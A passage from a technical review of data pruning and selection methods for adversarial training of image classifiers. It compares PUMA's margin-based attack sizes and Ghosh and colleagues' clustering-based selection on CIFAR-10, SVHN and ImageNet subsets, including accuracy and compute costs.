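They treat the choice of teacher as harmless. It is harmless in ordinary training, but not under attacks that can change every coordinate by ε. If the teacher used all 200 coordinates equally, the same attack could move an input about 14 times as far towards the boundary, and 11% of inputs could cross it before any pruning. The mechanism would be the same, but pruning could become harmful at a quite different point.

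### PUMA and a separate attack size for each image

Real images have no teacher to define their true margins, so PUMA estimates them by running DeepFool on a classifier that is already robust. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the image, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Further steps correct any overshoot. The image's margin, mᵢ, is the size of the resulting change to the image, with a negative sign if the classifier mislabels the clean image.

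PUMA then removes the images with the largest margins and gives each remaining image its own attack size:

$$\varepsilon_i=\max\big(-\varepsilon,\;\min(\varepsilon,\,m_i)\big)$$

With the usual ε of 8/255, an image with a margin of 12/255 is perturbed by the full 8/255, and one with a margin of 3/255 by only 3/255. If the margin is −2/255, a perturbation of size 2/255 moves the image towards its labelled class, lowering the loss. The aim is to train on informative images near the boundary, but not on perturbed versions that no longer fit their labels.

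Maroto and Frossard tested pruning on CIFAR-10 plus 1 million EDM-generated images, training a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 400 epochs. In the first five rows below, images are ranked by difficulty, measured by how often a model misclassifies the attacked image during training. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which is gradient-based and not part of AutoAttack.

| Images removed | Attack size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W |
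|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | Fixed | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Easiest 22% | Fixed | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Hardest 12% | Fixed | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% and hardest 12% | Fixed | 87.13% | 58.39% |
| None | By margin | 89.91% | 58.18% |
| Largest margins, about a fifth | By margin | 90.65% | 58.42% |
| Largest margins, margin model also trained on generated images | By margin | 91.37% | 58.53% |

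Random removal lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. With fixed attack sizes, removing the easiest images lowered it by 1.2 points, while removing both the easiest and the hardest did about as well as random removal. Removing hard images, which some work on the original datasets had favoured, helped robustness only in the first 100 to 150 epochs. By the end of training, removing larger numbers of hard images did worse than random removal.

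The best PUMA run gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy with almost no change in robust accuracy. Most of the gain that can be traced came from the attack sizes. With the margin model trained only on CIFAR-10, the attack sizes added 2.0 points without pruning, and pruning added 0.7. The last 0.7 came from the better-matched margin model, which changed both the attack sizes and the choice of images.

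The hardest images account for nearly all of this effect. In another test with the easiest 22% of images removed, using weaker attacks only on images the model had misclassified in every epoch raised clean accuracy from 88.87% to 90.66% and robust accuracy from 57.40% to 58.15%. Extending the rule to every image added almost nothing.

Weaker training attacks usually raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness, and lowering the TRADES penalty can have the same effect. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a larger network, reducing the penalty's weight from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 point. PUMA's trade-off looks much better, but it needs to be tested with AutoAttack, because GAIRAT's apparent advantage disappeared under that attack.

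PUMA did best when the margin model had the same architecture and training data as the final model. Using more accurate and robust margin models lowered robust accuracy, to 57.4% with a WideResNet-28 trained on the same data and to 54.8% with a WideResNet-70 trained with 50 million generated images. These models should have helped if PUMA worked by estimating the true boundary, so that explanation is also doubtful. The rule may work partly by fitting each attack to what that particular network can learn.

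### The failure on 100 ImageNet classes

Maroto and Frossard also tried PUMA on real photographs at a higher resolution. They grouped about 5.3 million images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection than ImageNet-1K, into 100 broad classes and trained a PreActResNet-18 with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, all images | 38.28% | 14.56% |
| PUMA, all images | 43.69% | 13.05% |
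| PUMA, 10% removed | 44.66% | 7.22% |

PUMA's attack sizes alone lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points, and removing a tenth of the images then nearly halved it. Maroto and Frossard attribute the loss to small margins. More than 80% of the images had margins below ε, so fewer than 20% received a full-strength attack. Removing the 10% of images with the largest margins therefore removed at least half of those that received one. This left the model very few examples from which to learn to resist attacks of the size used in testing.

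Many of the other perturbations probably made images easier to classify. The margins came from the TRADES model, which had a clean test accuracy of only 38%. It had made only about one pass through the training set, so its training accuracy was probably not much higher. If so, it misclassified more than half of the training images, and PUMA would have moved them towards their labels. On CIFAR-10, the margin models classify most images correctly, so this part of the rule affects far fewer images.

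Pruning didn't shorten these runs either. Every run lasted 107 epochs of 50,000 images, or 5.35 million images. That is about one pass through the full dataset, so when 10% of the data is removed, some images are repeated.

PUMA also takes extra computation before training starts. DeepFool needs gradients for every class, so it takes more computation as the number of classes grows. For the 100-class experiment, Maroto and Frossard replaced it with a faster method that takes small attack steps until the prediction changes, then narrows down the distance by repeated halving. If this takes 10 passes per image, measuring all the margins would take 53 million passes, nearly as many as the 59 million for a full training run with a 10-step attack. Training the margin model took another full run. In total, PUMA would use almost three times the computation of ordinary TRADES training.

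Measuring margins is less of a burden on CIFAR-10 because the model uses each image many times. But the best result there also required a full training run on the unpruned data to produce the margin model. Using a published robust model would avoid that run, although margins from larger models lowered robustness in the tests above. Measuring margins during training worked without pruning, reaching 90.87% clean and 57.49% robust accuracy, but training failed to converge when those margins were also used to prune the data.

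### Selecting or generating images near the boundary

Ghosh and colleagues select images before adversarial training with a model that needs no attacks. They train an ordinary classifier on the labelled data for 100 epochs, which takes about 55 minutes on CIFAR-10, and use it to label the extra images. They then group those images into clusters according to the classifier's internal features, using k-means, an algorithm that places each point with its nearest cluster centre. If d₁ and d₂ are an image's distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres, the method ranks images by

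$$\Delta d=d_2-d_1$$

An image at distances of 4.0 and 4.1 from two clusters scores 0.1, the difference between them, and lies almost midway between the clusters, while an image at distances of 2 and 6 scores 4 and lies well inside one cluster. A low score is therefore a sign that an image is near the decision boundary, and the score takes little computation.

On CIFAR-10, the best mixture took 40% of the subset from the images with the smallest scores, which are near the boundary, and filled the other 60% at random. Ghosh and colleagues say that a higher share of near-boundary images causes overfitting. The perceptron model suggests another possible reason to limit their share, which is that attacks push more of these images across the true boundary as it grows.

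For CIFAR-10, they drew subsets from two pools, one of 500,000 unlabelled photographs from Tiny Images and one of 1 million images generated by an older diffusion model. Every run trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES. The learning rate fell in steps for every row of the table except the last, where it fell gradually along a cosine curve.

| Extra images | Epochs | AutoAttack, photographs | AutoAttack, generated images |
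|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 75 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 10%, random | 100 | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| 10%, clustering | 100 | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| 20%, random | 100 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 20%, clustering | 100 | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| All, stopped early | 100 | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| All, full length | 200 or 400 | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| All, full length, cosine | 200 or 400 | 59.8% | 59.9% |

Clustering beat random selection by about 3 points or more in each case, a larger advantage than most selection rules have shown in adversarial training. It also beat two related methods, one that picks the images with the least confident predictions and one that uses overlapping Gaussian clusters. But with a ResNet-18 and 20% of the photographs, it beat random selection by only 0.9 points under PGD.

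On SVHN, with an ε of 0.015 (about half the usual limit for CIFAR-10), 10% of the extra images, selected by clustering, worked almost as well as all of them. AutoAttack accuracy was 75.2% with real images and 74.8% with generated ones, compared with 75.3% and 75.2% for the full pools. Random selection gave 73.0% and 72.4%. Replacing the predicted labels with the true ones hardly changed the results, so wrong labels on images near the boundary don't seem to do much harm here.

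The claim of nearly identical robustness with a tenth of the data fits SVHN but not CIFAR-10, where keeping 10% reduced robustness by about 3 points. Keeping 20% reduced it by 0.8 points with photographs and 1.2 with generated images, but the gaps grow to 2.0 and 2.7 when measured against the stronger cosine runs. Ghosh and colleagues report one figure for each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

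A test on chest X-rays adds little evidence. The clustering method reached 56% robust accuracy with 10% of the extra images, compared with 53% for a random 10% and 58% for all of them. The task has two equally common classes, so guessing would give 50%. The test set contains about 170 images, so the 3-point lead over random selection is a difference of about five images.

### How much of the time saving comes from selection?

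Generating, selecting and training with 20% of the generated CIFAR-10 images took 19.1 hours, compared with 61.0 hours for the full pool, which is 3.2 times as fast. The whole saving came from training for fewer epochs. The selected run took 14.25 hours for 100 epochs and the full-pool run took 57.1 hours for 400, or about 8.6 minutes per epoch in both cases.

Stopping the full-pool run at epoch 100 would have saved slightly more time than training on the clustered subset, because it needs no selection. It would have taken about 18.2 hours, including 3.9 hours to generate the images. With generated images, the early-stopped run reached 55.9% robust accuracy and the clustered subset 57.2%, a gain of 1.3 points from selection. With photographs, the figures were 57.6% and 57.8%, a gain of only 0.2 points. A random 20% subset did worse than the full pool in both cases.

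Ghosh and colleagues say that training converges faster on the selected images, but an earlier peak in accuracy can also mean that a model starts to overfit sooner. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs, accuracy peaked at epoch 171 with 50,000 generated images, 274 with 100,000 and 365 with 200,000, and the peak was lower for the smaller pools. The comparison at epoch 100 is therefore better evidence of faster learning than the timing of the peak, and it clearly favours selection only for the generated pool.

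Even that comparison may understate how well training on the full pool works. Under the cosine schedule, the early-stopped runs reached only 50.4% and 48.6%, which Ghosh and colleagues present as a larger advantage for selection. But these seem to be longer runs that they stopped while the learning rate was still high. They don't report a run with a schedule planned for 100 epochs, which would have completed the decay and could well have given a better result.

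Selection also requires tuning the share of images near the boundary. The best share was 40% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on SVHN. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on careful tuning. If each candidate value takes a 14-hour run, trying four values takes nearly as long as training once on the full pool for 400 epochs.

Generating fewer images in the first place gives a more convincing saving. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tune the diffusion model with an added penalty on d₂ − d₁, so that it produces more images between clusters. Fine-tuning took 0.43 hours and generating 200,000 images took 0.77 hours, while generating 1 million images and selecting from them took almost 4.9 hours. The total run time fell to 15.7 hours, and AutoAttack accuracy was 57.4%. Too much fine-tuning made the images hard to recognize and lowered robust accuracy.

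This advantage should grow with the size of the pool. At their speed of 71 images a second, 100 million images would take 16 days to generate, while 20 million would take just over three. The advantage matters less for CIFAR-10, because others can reuse the generated images that Wang and colleagues released.

Neither group tested pruning at the scale of the leading models. Ghosh and colleagues used pools of up to 1 million images. Maroto and Frossard used up to 10 million generated images with a ResNet-18, and found that robustness dropped sharply beyond a certain pruning ratio, which was about the same for pools of 200,000, 1 million and 10 million. Nobody appears to have pruned a pool of 50 million images and then trained a large network for 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that discarding images would do the most harm in that setting.
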